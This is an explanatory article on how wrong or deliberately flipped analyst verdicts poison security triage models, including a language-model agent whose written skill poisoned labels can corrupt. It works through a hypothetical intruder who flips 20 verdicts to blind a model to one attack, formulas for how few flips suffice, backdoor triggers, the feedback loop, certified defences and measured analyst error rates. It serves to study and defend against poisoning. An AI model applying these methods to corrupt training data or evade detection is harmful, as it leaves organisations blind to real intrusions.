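# Data poisoning and rollback in security models trained on analysts' verdicts

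## How analysts' verdicts become training data

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for signs of attack. When detection software raises an alert, an analyst reads it, decides whether it needs a response, and records a verdict of attack, harmless or false alarm. In some centres, engineers use these verdicts as labelled examples to train a triage model, which decides or suggests which new alerts to close and which to send to a person.

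A bad label is any training label that is wrong, whatever the cause. Tired or badly informed people produce bad labels by mistake, and these are usually called label noise. Poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what a model learns. Its simplest form, label flipping, changes only the labels, not the examples. Accidental and deliberate bad labels can both teach the triage model to close alerts about a real attack, and correcting a verdict later does not correct a model already trained on it. Someone has to find the bad labels and trace the model's error to the ones that caused it. The team can then restore an earlier version of the model (rollback) or remove the bad examples' effect from the current one (unlearning).

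### From alert to label

Security operations centres automate triage because analysts cannot read every event. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google narrows about 250 billion log events a day to a few cases for analysts to review. One of Google's detectors looks for reverse shells, commands that make a compromised machine connect out to the attacker and hand over control. A deliberately loose set of text-matching rules passes about 70,000 events a day, and a classifier cuts these to about five. Software then merges duplicates, leaving analysts roughly one ticket every two days. An analyst closes each ticket as a false positive or escalates it.

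An analyst's verdict goes into a store of labelled examples. Every day, a training job builds a new model from this store and 20,000 synthetic command lines. A calibration step then sets the score threshold above which an event becomes a ticket. The new model and threshold go into service together, so a verdict can change which tickets analysts see the next day.

On a year's worth of distinct command lines, the model retrained daily found 53 real reverse shells and raised 30 false alarms, while a model trained once found 43 and raised 107. But the analyst judges a ticket with everything attached to it, while the model trains on a command line, so the label may not fit the example. Momeni and colleagues note that an analyst may escalate a ticket for reasons outside the command line, or close it because of an unrelated issue.

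### AACT, a classifier trained on triage decisions

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that the security company Sophos runs in a managed SOC, which watches the networks of many client organisations. When an analyst there thinks an alert deserves more work, she adds it to an investigation, and the alert generally gets its final label after review and clean-up. An alert that she leaves out is labelled "benign" at once, so that label takes less work to produce. Most triage takes between one and 16 minutes. The system learns to predict whether an analyst would investigate an alert, which amounts to predicting an attack only to the extent that the analysts are right.

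Most of the model's inputs are summaries of earlier decisions. For each new alert the software looks up past alerts of the same category (roughly, the same detection rule) and computes

investigated share = alerts that analysts investigated ÷ alerts that analysts resolved

over the last 1, 7 and 30 days, once for the client concerned and once for all clients together. It computes the same shares for the users and machines in the alert and keeps the highest. It also adds the corresponding shares of "malicious" labels, the time since the category last appeared, and a few fixed properties of the alert. A gradient-boosted classifier, which sums many small decision trees, turns all this into a probability. Below a chosen threshold the system closes the alert before anyone sees it; the rest go to the analysts in order of score. Of all the inputs, the client's own investigated share for the category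 moved the predictions most.

A wrong verdict can therefore affect alert scores in two ways, through retraining and through the running count of recent decisions. The live system updates that count within five minutes, so a bad label shifts the scores of similar alerts without any retraining. Turcotte and colleagues regard the first route as a minor problem, because clients report most mislabelled alerts and staff correct them before the next model is trained. They concede that the second route is a problem.

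To keep the model from training on its own verdicts, AACT's training set excludes alerts that the system closed itself. Of the 1,202,868 alerts in the six-month dataset, AACT had closed 728,834 on its own, which left 474,034 for training. The live system also sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise close, spread evenly over the alert categories, so that it continues to collect human verdicts on such alerts.

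Over six months in service, AACT removed 61% of alerts from the queue with a false negative rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per client per week. The rate was measured against analysts' verdicts on the diverted sample, so it excludes mistakes that the model and the analyst shared. In all but two cases, the event behind a missed alert had also raised other alerts that the model scored correctly. Both exceptions were traced to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. Two events are very few, and no attacker had tampered with the labels, but they show wrong verdicts leading to missed events in a working SOC.

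### Four designs

Periodic retraining is the simplest way to learn from verdicts. At intervals, engineers replace the old model with a new one trained on verdicts from a training window, the span of past verdicts that still count. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, find that most earlier attempts to combine analysts and models work this way, and object that it delays the use of human expertise. The delay also leaves time for corrections. In Google's window, a verdict's weight falls linearly to zero over 180 days, so a bad label has the most influence when it is new but drops out within half a year even if nobody corrects it.

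Anomaly-detection models can also depend on analysts' verdicts. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares three triage methods on 74,909 analyst-labelled production alerts. One is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input and flags whatever it reproduces badly. It trains only on past benign alerts, so if an analyst marks an attack as benign, the attack becomes part of what the model treats as normal.

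In active learning, the model chooses which alerts analysts label, usually those near the boundary between closing and escalating, where it should learn most from an answer. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists a system by Kim and Dán that tripled the value of each label, though only in simulation. Momeni and colleagues also use the term active learning, but their system sends analysts the highest-scoring events. They argue that attacks are so rare in company logs that every confirmed one is worth learning from. This saves analysts' time, but if the model has come to score a type of attack low, analysts never see it through this channel and can't give the verdict that would correct the model. AACT's diverted sample is meant to fill this gap.

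Continual learning updates the existing model in small steps instead of building a new one. Because each update tends to overwrite older knowledge, designers often keep a replay buffer, a store of old examples that they mix into every update. The model then trains on any bad label in the buffer repeatedly until someone removes it. The nearest counterpart in alert triage is the repository of analyst-validated alerts that Jalalvand and colleagues propose. When a new alert matches a stored one, the analyst's stored priority overrides the model's, and the alert skips the component that would otherwise decide whether to ask a person. The same stored alerts can later retrain the model, after which operators may delete the older ones. Jalalvand and colleagues tested their framework on two public network-intrusion datasets, so their results provide little evidence of how real analysts would fill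 such a store.

Agents built on language models can learn from verdicts without any change to the model itself, through updates to written instructions or a memory that the agent consults with each alert. In an interview for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees reported a language-model application that already triages "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places too quickly for its user to have travelled between them.

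*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) presents an agent that follows a "skill", a document of at most a few thousand words with principles, decision steps and edge cases. A language model drafts the skill from 100 recent alerts with their verdicts, then revises it wherever the agent's answers and the verdicts disagree. The system accepts a skill only if its recall on those alerts is 100%, meaning that the agent flags every alert that an analyst escalated. If someone flips the verdict on an attack to "dismiss", this rule no longer covers that alert, and an agent that escalates it appears to be raising a false alarm. The revision prompt adds to the problem. Where similar alerts have different verdicts, it directs the language model to find the feature that separates them and write it into the skill as a condition. This is sensible when both verdicts are honest, but if one was flipped, the language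 model is looking for a reason to ignore an attack. Chen and colleagues state that they assume nobody manipulates the labels. One advantage of a short written skill is that an operator can read it.

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which classifies emails that employees report as suspicious and closes the false alarms itself, keeps analysts' feedback in memory as "lessons". To teach the agent, an analyst who changes a classification must also write a reason, tick a box, preview the lesson and save it. Software checks the text for relevance and for conflict with earlier feedback. This process is more deliberate than AACT's automatic count. However, the conflict check can let an earlier false lesson block a later true one. An analyst with ordinary permissions can add a lesson, but only a Security Administrator can reject one. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* extends learning from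 explicit feedback to other supported alert types.

### Who can corrupt a label

Honest mistakes by analysts are probably the most common source of wrong verdicts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that floods of alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure wear down analysts' attention and make their decisions less consistent. An analyst in a managed SOC also has to switch between clients all day and may not know what is normal for each one. How often these conditions lead to wrong verdicts has to be measured.

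An insider has the same access and a motive, such as a bribe, a grudge, or activity of their own to hide. They know which alerts colleagues rarely reopen, and false verdicts under the insider's own name look like routine work.

An intruder who takes over an analyst's account gains that analyst's permissions, which may include the right to change old verdicts. Sophos relies on late corrections to clean its training data, and any label store that accepts such corrections must give someone that right. An intruder who has it can change months of verdicts in one session, although a log of changes, such as the label history that AACT keeps with each alert, can help investigators trace what was changed.

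Outsiders can influence labels without an account by sending events that mislead the analyst or the detector. An attacker might repeat a harmless action that resembles the first step of an attack until analysts close such alerts by habit. Turcotte and colleagues rate this risk as low because the attacker would have to mimic benign activity consistently and would more likely try to evade the detectors altogether. Their argument is reasonable for outsiders but doesn't apply to someone who can write verdicts directly.

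Finally, the labeller may be a machine. A triage agent that resolves alerts as false positives leaves records that look much like an analyst's, and if a later model trains on them, it treats the agent's mistakes as ground truth. AACT avoids this by excluding its own closures from its training data, which works only if the label store records who or what gave each verdict. Synthetic examples raise a similar problem. At Google, a language model writes and classifies the command lines and a second model call checks them. If both make the same error, it enters the training data with no analyst involved.

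### What an attacker may want

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim. Most of those papers concern image classifiers, but the same categories apply to triage. NIST, the US standards institute, uses nearly the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

An attacker may want the model to make more errors on everything. In a SOC, analysts would then go back to reading the whole queue or switch the model off. Such an attack is easy to notice because overall accuracy falls.

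Blinding the model to one attack type is harder to notice. The attacker corrupts only the labels that affect one kind of alert, and the model handles the rest as before. If that kind makes up a tiny share of the traffic, average accuracy hardly changes.

A backdoor is narrower still, affecting only events that contain a chosen feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be an odd file name or a particular string in a command. The attacker plants training examples that contain the trigger with the label "harmless", and the model learns to treat it as a sign of safety. The model still flags attacks without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary attacks doesn't reveal the backdoor. Label flipping alone produces a backdoor only if the trigger already occurs in the stored alerts, so the attacker usually has to send events as well as change verdicts.

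### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a SOC retrains its triage model at the end of each week on the last 26 weeks of verdicts. Analysts record 2,000 verdicts a week, so the training window holds 52,000. One alert pattern appears five times a week, and one of the five is an attack, so the window contains 130 alerts of this pattern, 26 of them attacks. The model automatically closes any alert it estimates has less than a 5% chance of being an attack. When verdicts are honest, 20% of the alerts with this pattern are labelled as attacks, far above the threshold, and every one goes to an analyst.

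At the end of week 30, shortly before the weekly retraining, an intruder who has taken over an analyst's account opens the label store. The intruder changes the 20 most recent attack verdicts on this pattern, which cover the attacks of weeks 11 to 30, to "harmless". The six from weeks 5 to 10 keep their correct labels, as do all other alerts in the window. The intruder has altered one in every 2,600 verdicts and no recorded events.

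## What theory says about how few bad labels are enough

The effect of the intruder's 20 changes is easiest to calculate for a triage model that only counts verdicts. For each alert pattern, the model divides the number of attack verdicts in the training window by the total number of verdicts, and it closes new alerts with that pattern if the result is below 5%. Triage models in use are more complicated, but AACT's most influential input is a similar ratio, the share of a client's alerts in a category that were investigated.

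### Twenty verdicts out of 52,000

Before the intrusion, the estimate for the pattern is 26/130, or 20%. After the intruder changes 20 attack verdicts to "harmless", it falls to 6/130, or 4.6%, and from week 31 the model closes every alert with this pattern. With 19 changes, the estimate would have been 7/130, or 5.4%, and the alerts would still have gone to an analyst.

An outsider who can't change verdicts could instead send harmless events that raise the same alert, and let analysts label them correctly. That takes 391 extra alerts (26/521 is just under 5%), three times as many as the pattern normally produces in 26 weeks. In general, if a pattern has N verdicts, A of them "attack", and the model closes alerts below a threshold τ, the attacker needs

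flips: more than A − τN

added harmless alerts: more than A/τ − N

Neither formula depends on the size of the label store. If the SOC had ten times as many alerts of other kinds, the intruder would still need 20 flips, which would then be 0.004% of the labels instead of 0.04%. A stricter threshold helps mainly against the outsider. Lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the number of alerts the outsider must add from 391 to 2,471, but raises the number of labels the intruder must flip only from 20 to 25.

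Overall accuracy does not reveal this failure. Before the change, the model sent all five weekly alerts with this pattern to an analyst, and four were harmless. Now it closes all five, which is the right decision for the four harmless ones. The share of alerts it handles correctly therefore rises by three in 2,000, while its recall on this attack falls from 100% to zero.

### The feedback loop

Analysts give no verdict on alerts that the model closes. If the SOC leaves such alerts out of its training data, as AACT does, no new verdicts on this pattern enter the window after week 30, while the old ones leave it at five a week. The oldest, from weeks 5 to 10, include the six attack verdicts that the intruder left alone.

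| Retraining at the end of week | Verdicts on the pattern | Labelled "attack" | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| 30 | 130 | 6 | 4.6% |
| 31 | 125 | 5 | 4.0% |
| 32 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% |
| 33 | 115 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 34 | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 35 | 105 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 36 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The intruder does not need to do anything more after week 30. By week 36 the window contains 100 verdicts on the pattern, all "harmless", and an engineer who looks only at the current training data finds no disagreement to investigate. At the end of week 56 the last of these verdicts expires and the model has no data on the pattern. If the model sends unfamiliar patterns to an analyst, the attack becomes visible again at that point, 26 weeks after week 30. If the SOC had recorded the model's own closures as harmless verdicts, those verdicts would have replaced the expiring ones and the error would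 never have ended.

Sending analysts a sample of the alerts that the model would otherwise close weakens the loop, but slowly for a rare pattern. If the sample were one alert in 20, an analyst would see this pattern about once in four weeks and a real attack about once in 20 weeks. Adding one correct attack verdict to the 100 harmless verdicts of week 36 would raise the estimate only to 1%. AACT spreads its sample evenly over alert categories, which gives rare categories a better chance of review.

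An honest analyst takes much longer to do the same damage. Say nobody touches the old verdicts, but from week 31 the analyst who handles this pattern mistakes every new attack for a harmless event. Each week one correct attack verdict leaves the window and a wrong one enters it, so the estimate falls by 1/130, or about 0.8 percentage points. It drops below 5% at the end of week 50, after 20 weeks. This takes as many bad labels as in the intruder's case, but until the estimate drops below 5%, every attack still reaches a person, and colleagues or clients have 20 opportunities to notice the mistake.

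### Poisoning as a two-level problem

With a counting model, anyone can work out which labels to flip. For other models the attacker has to anticipate what the training algorithm will make of the changed data, and researchers therefore write poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, state it for label flipping in roughly this form:

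choose u to maximise (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(w, (xⱼ, yⱼ))

subject to w = Train(S_u) and Σᵢ uᵢ = p

S is the training set of m examples, each with features xᵢ and a label yᵢ. The attacker chooses u, a list of m zeros and ones in which uᵢ = 1 means that label i is flipped, and can flip at most p labels. S_u is the training set after the flips. Train is the defender's learning algorithm, and w is the set of model parameters it produces. The loss ℓ is large when the model is wrong about an example, and the attacker averages it over n separate examples (xⱼ, yⱼ). The upper level is the choice of u, and the lower level is the defender's training run, which has to be repeated for every u the attacker considers.

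This version describes an attacker who wants more errors of every kind. To make a model miss one attack, the attacker replaces the average loss with the loss on a single event. In the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), the attacker minimises ℓ(w, (xₜ, y_adv)), where xₜ is the target event and y_adv is the label the attacker wants it to receive. The attacker in the survey may also alter the training examples themselves, within set limits.

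Trying every possible u is infeasible because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose just ten labels out of 1,000 (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024, *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*). Paudice and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which tries flipping each label in turn, retrains the model each time, keeps the most harmful flip, and repeats until it has made p flips. This search can miss the most harmful combination, and it is still slow because it trains up to 2.5 million models for 5,000 examples and 500 flips.

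Decision trees need separate treatment because their training objective has no gradient for an attacker to follow. Calzavara and colleagues' Timber attack instead exploits how a tree splits its data. The top split depends on all the examples, so one flipped label rarely changes it. Lower splits depend on fewer examples and change more easily, so Timber often needs to retrain only a small branch to measure the effect of a flip. This also suggests why rare alert patterns are vulnerable in tree models, since a pattern with few examples tends to fall in a small branch where a few labels decide the outcome. Timber works on single trees and on random forests, whose trees are independent. It does not cover AACT's boosted trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.

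For at least one family of models, finding the exact number of bad labels needed to change a prediction takes little computation. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a neural network of unlimited width behaves like a simpler method based on similarities between examples. With strong enough regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model simple), the network's prediction is a weighted vote of all the training labels, where each label's weight depends on how similar its example is to the new input. If there are two classes, the best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, starting with the largest, until the prediction changes. The counting model is a crude version of this, in which alerts with the same pattern as the new one have full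 weight and all others have none. For a model between these two, which pools similar patterns, it takes more bad labels to make the model miss an attack if the neighbouring patterns are mostly attacks, and fewer if they are mostly harmless.

All these calculations assume an attacker who knows the training data and the algorithm. Paudice and colleagues admit this is unrealistic but justify it as a worst case. The intruder in the example needs much less knowledge, because someone who knows the pattern but not the threshold can flip all 26 attack verdicts.

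### A limit that no algorithm can beat

A better learning algorithm can't remove the problem entirely. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider a learner that asks for labelled examples one at a time. With probability β, an adversary who knows the true rule and everything the learner has done so far supplies the example instead. The learner has to find a rule that is wrong on less than a share ε of genuine positive examples, and likewise of genuine negative ones. For almost any family of rules, Kearns and Li prove that no learner can guarantee this unless

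β < ε/(1 + ε)

however much data and computing power it has. For an error of at most 10%, the adversary's share must stay below 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%.

The proof compares two rules that agree on most events and disagree on two kinds, u and w. Under the first rule u is an attack and w is harmless, and under the second it is the reverse. Suppose the first rule is true and u makes up a share ε of genuine attacks. When the learner asks for an example of an attack, the adversary chooses the example with probability β, and always supplies w, falsely presented as an attack. Otherwise the learner gets a genuine attack, so it receives u with probability (1 − β)ε. When β = (1 − β)ε, the learner receives u and w equally often, and it would receive the same mixture if the second rule were true and the adversary supplied u. If the adversary does the same with the harmless examples, no learner can tell which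 rule is true. Solving for β gives the limit, ε/(1 + ε).

So the adversary only has to match the genuine evidence on the disputed events, however small a part of the data they are. In the invented example, the attacks with the chosen pattern are 26 of 52,000 verdicts, or 0.05%. A guarantee that the model won't miss all of them requires an overall error below 0.05%, which also limits malicious examples to just under 0.05%, or fewer than 26 in the window. The counting model fails at 20 malicious examples. The limit of fewer than 26 is a rough translation of the theory, because Kearns and Li measure errors on attacks and harmless events separately.

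The limit applies to the worst possible mix of events, so a particular model on particular data may tolerate more. Kearns and Li also show that, with enough examples, a learner that picks a rule with nearly the fewest disagreements with its data will succeed if β is below ε/4, although finding such a rule may take impractically long.

The limits are much tighter for learners trained on only one class. Kearns and Li show that if the rule to be learned requires certain yes-or-no features, chosen from n possible ones, a learner with only positive or only negative examples can tolerate a bad-label rate of at most ε/(n − 1), where ε is the allowed error. With 21 features and an allowed error of 10%, that is 0.5%. The same limit applies to random mislabelling. Autoencoders trained only on past benign alerts are one-class learners too, and although the theorem doesn't cover neural networks, it is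 a reason to be careful about which verdicts they train on.

### Why random errors do less damage

Learners that see both classes tolerate random label errors far better than adversarial ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) summarises the established results. If each label flips independently with a fixed probability below one half, many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy, given enough data. Against an adversary, however, the share of corrupted examples is essentially a lower bound on the error.

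Suppose 10% of all verdicts in the invented window, or 5,200 labels, were wrong at random. On average, 2.6 of the 26 attacks with the chosen pattern would be labelled harmless, and 10.4 of the 104 harmless alerts with that pattern would be labelled attacks. The estimated share of attacks among these alerts would rise from 20% to 26%, and the alerts would still go to an analyst. If the intruder had flipped 20 labels at random, there would have been about a 1% chance of changing the label on at least one of the 26 attacks.

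Random errors also leave a regular bias that one can subtract. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse class-conditional noise, in which the error rate depends only on the true class. Let ρ₊ be the share of real attacks that analysts record as harmless and ρ₋ the share of harmless alerts that they record as attacks, with ρ₊ + ρ₋ below 1. Then for any kind of alert

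observed attack share = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × true attack share

If both rates are 10%, a true share of 20% appears as 26%, and anyone who knows the rates can calculate the true share from the observed one. They can also leave the data alone and move the threshold, since a 5% limit on the true share corresponds to a 14% limit on the observed share.

For models that learn by minimising a loss, Natarajan and colleagues change the loss itself. For an alert that an analyst has recorded as an attack, the corrected loss is

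[(1 − ρ₋) × loss if it is an attack − ρ₊ × loss if it is harmless] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

and for a recorded harmless alert the two classes and the two rates change places. Averaged over the random errors, this equals the ordinary loss on the true labels. On an artificial dataset their methods kept more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. The correction has a cost, since dividing by a small number magnifies chance variation. With both rates at 40%, the divisor is 0.2, and the model needs many more examples to reach the same accuracy.

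Natarajan and colleagues mention deliberate corruption as one source of noisy labels, but their proofs require errors to be independent and to occur at the same rate for every example of a class. The intruder's flips violate this condition. Suppose the window holds 1,000 attacks of all kinds. Twenty flips then give a ρ₊ of 2%, and correcting for that raises the estimate for the pattern from 4.6% to 4.7%, still below the threshold. Within the pattern, however, 20 of the 26 attacks were flipped, a rate of 77% that is hidden by averaging over all attacks. An honest analyst who always misreads one kind of attack violates the condition too, so the reassuring results on random noise cover innocent mistakes only if they are spread evenly.

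### Defences that come with a guarantee

Some defences can prove that a limited number of changed labels will not alter a given prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a proof, called a certificate, by dividing the training data. (Dividing it can also make it cheaper to delete examples later.) Their method against label flipping has three steps:

1. Sort the training examples without looking at their labels and deal them out into k separate parts. Since the labels play no role, flipping one can't move an example to another part.
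2. Train one model on the labels of each part. All k models may use features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset.
3. Let the k models vote on each new input, and return the class with the most votes.

One flipped label affects one part and so can change at most one model's vote. In the worst case this vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The number of flips that cannot change the result is therefore

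(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

after subtracting one from the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up. With 25 models and a vote of 19 to 6 for "attack", the lead is 13 and the certificate is six flips. After six, the vote is at worst 13 to 12. A seventh could make it 12 to 13.

No certificate can exceed k/2, so strong guarantees require many parts, which leaves each model fewer labels to learn from. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 3,000 parts of 20 labels each. Individual models were right 58% of the time, but their vote was right 94% of the time, and at least half of the test images had a certificate of 645 flips or more. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, they used 1,000 parts, and at least half of the test images had a certificate of 392 flips or more.

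These results hold only if the attacker changes nothing but labels. An outsider who triggers alerts can also add or remove examples. The best median certificate against that kind of attack on CIFAR-10 was nine, meaning that for at least half the test images, adding or removing up to nine training examples provably could not change the prediction. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens this guarantee by using each example to train several models.

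Levine and Feizi's formula assumes that one flip is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips each model needs. If every model in the 19-to-6 vote needed at least three, an attacker would need at least 21 flips to change the required seven votes, and the certificate would rise from six to 20. In one setting on CIFAR-10, this approach gave a median certificate of 219 flips with ten parts, compared with 173 flips with 1,000 parts. The calculation is exact only for networks of unlimited width. In their comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than a vote of models trained on parts of it.

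Dividing the data gives less protection for the rare pattern in the invented example. Suppose the SOC splits its window into 25 parts and trains a counting model on each. An average part contains five alerts with the pattern, about one of them an attack. If the 26 attack verdicts are spread at random, about nine parts receive none, and their models vote to close the alert. The vote is then roughly 16 to nine for sending the alert to an analyst, which gives a certificate of three. Four well-chosen flips would reverse the vote, whereas the single model withstood 19. Even if every part received an attack, making the vote 25 to zero, 13 flips would be enough. If the system closed an alert only when all 25 models agreed, the intruder would have to flip all 26 verdicts, but a false alarm from any one model would send an alert to an analyst.

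Summary figures hide this weakness. A median certificate of 392 flips doesn't show how low the certificates are for the half of the test inputs below the median, and every alert about a rare attack could be in that half. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, while the pattern here has 26 attacks. Some other defences guarantee average accuracy, which is even weaker protection for rare attacks. A model with a guaranteed error of at most 1% may be wrong about 520 of the 52,000 alerts, 20 times the number of attacks with this pattern. Kearns and Li point out that a learner may in effect ignore very unlikely examples because they add so little to the total error.

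A certificate for a single alert avoids the averaging, but it guarantees only that the prediction will stay the same. If the models already vote to close a real attack, the guarantee applies to that wrong prediction. A limit on flipped labels also doesn't account for the feedback loop, in which most of the missing attack verdicts are ones no analyst had the chance to record.

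## How often verdicts are wrong without an attacker

A team that trains on verdicts needs to know how often analysts are wrong and whether their mistakes are more common on particular kinds of alert. Direct measurements are rare because most researchers ask analysts about their work instead of testing it. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reviewed two decades of research and found 55 relevant papers with user studies. Of these, 34 relied on interviews and only seven on a field exercise.

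### Twelve analysts and six alarms

In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking countries six cases drawn from that SOC's past alarms. The analysts decided whether each alarm was true or false and wrote down why. They had their usual tools, 30 minutes for all six cases, and no contact with each other. The researchers took the right answers from the SOC's incident records and its database of machines.

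| Alarm | Answer in the study | Right | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Permitted developer traffic | False alarm | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's control server | Real threat | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Quarantined malicious script | Real threat | 10 | 1 | 1 |

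The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. Errors on the two real threats matter most for a triage model, because they put attacks into the training data as harmless events. Analysts made this error in four of the 23 answers on these threats, or 17%. If they made such mistakes evenly in the invented example, they would mislabel four or five of the 26 attacks, and the estimate for the pattern would fall from 20% to about 16.5%, which is still high enough for the alerts to go to an analyst.

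The errors in the test were not spread evenly, however. A quarter of the analysts misjudged the contact with the control server, but none misjudged the vulnerability scan. Two analysts gave five of the nine wrong answers. With so few participants, some of this may be chance. But if a SOC sends all alerts of one kind to the same analyst, that analyst's weakness affects every verdict on them.

Fewer than four in ten correct decisions came with a valid reason. All 11 analysts who answered the developer case got it right, but only one could explain why it was a false alarm, and some said the traffic just felt normal. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, and one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning. Correct verdicts without valid reasons may still be hard to audit, because a later reviewer finds nothing in the record to check.

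One of the six official answers is doubtful. Moosmann and colleagues list the connectivity check as a false alarm, but they say in a footnote that the machine should never have produced such traffic and that the alarm was true. If the footnote is right, nine analysts were wrong on this case instead of three, and overall accuracy drops from 83% to 75%. The doubt remains even though the researchers had the incident records and a colleague with inside knowledge of the SOC, which is far more than an analyst has at the end of a shift.

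Based on each person's results, two randomly chosen analysts who both answered a case gave the same answer, right or wrong, about 78% of the time, averaged over the six cases. Neither this figure nor the 83% is an estimate of everyday performance, because the researchers chose the cases for variety and difficulty, and a working analyst can ask a colleague.

### Real events that nobody minds

Some disagreement comes from the categories. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's description of their own alarms, not a measured rate. One survey respondent reported finding a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

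Most of the "99%" were what one interviewee called benign triggers. The detection rule correctly finds what it was written to find, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity or has decided to accept it. For example, rules that detect outdated versions of Java fire constantly at companies that still run them. Other cases are harder to classify. One client sells an item called a "drop table", apparently a piece of furniture, and every sale raises an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that gets a database to run the attacker's commands. The rule matches the text it looks for, even though nobody sent a database command.

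If analysts record both faulty-rule alerts and accurate alerts about permitted behaviour as false positives, a triage model can't distinguish them. The difference matters because permission applies only to a particular machine, user or period. A scan by the company's own scanner is harmless, but the same scan from a receptionist's laptop may be the start of an intrusion. A model trained only on the scan and its "false positive" label may learn to close both alerts.

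Microsoft gives its customers a separate category for such events, "benign positive", which it treats as informational. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a system that suggests grades for incidents (groups of related alerts) and a public dataset called GUIDE. The dataset holds one million incidents with 1.6 million alerts, collected over two weeks from 6,100 organisations in one region. The customers' own analysts graded each incident as a true positive, a false positive or a benign positive.

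Adding the benign positive category has not ended the confusion. Microsoft's model gave a different grade from the analysts on 614 of 9,160 test incidents, and 81.1% of these mismatches involved benign positives. Freitas and Gharib mainly blame the lack of a standard definition, which leads to inconsistent grades both between SOCs and within them. Their explanation is plausible, but the count is weak evidence for it. Four of the six possible kinds of mismatch involve benign positives, and more than half the test incidents have that grade, so many of the model's errors would involve it even if every analyst used the same definition. The share of benign positives ranges from 28% to 70% across 12 regions, which could reflect different grading habits or different alerts.

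The model gave a different grade to 220 of the 1,149 test incidents that analysts had graded as true positives, or 19%, and called 170 of them benign positives. Freitas and Gharib describe this kind of disagreement as rare and put it at 2.4%, but that is a share of all incidents in the test. Either the model or the analysts may be wrong when they disagree. GUIDE's grades are described as ground truth, but they are one organisation's recorded opinion of each incident.

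Security experts have since reviewed part of GUIDE with full context, though for another purpose. For *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026), they went through the queues of 499 organisations and picked the 20 incidents in each that deserved attention first. They had to produce new labels because the original grades don't show urgency, and two true positives can differ in how soon they need a response.

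Unclear terms may also explain a dispute about how much false alarms matter. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found that practitioners did not see false positives as a significant problem. Someone who counts benign triggers as correct detections can report few false positives in a queue that a colleague finds full of them. Chen and colleagues cite the Kokulu study for its finding that unresolved disagreements between SOC managers and analysts harm the SOC. The Kokulu study is qualitative and does not measure how often a manager and an analyst would reach different verdicts on the same alert.

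### Missing context, bulk closing and late evidence

Analysts often judge an event without knowing what the organisation was doing at the time. At one SOC that Alahmadi and colleagues visited, analysts investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a newly installed security tool. The networking team, who sat beside them, didn't know about the tool either. Analysts who serve government clients may never see the network diagrams they need, because the diagrams are classified. In a managed SOC, the contract determines which logs the client shares.

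More data would not prevent all such errors. Participants in the test by Moosmann and colleagues also complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the machine database, and they had not found it in the time available. A label store doesn't show whether an analyst lacked access to information or didn't find it in time, although the first problem calls for better access and the second for better tools or more time.

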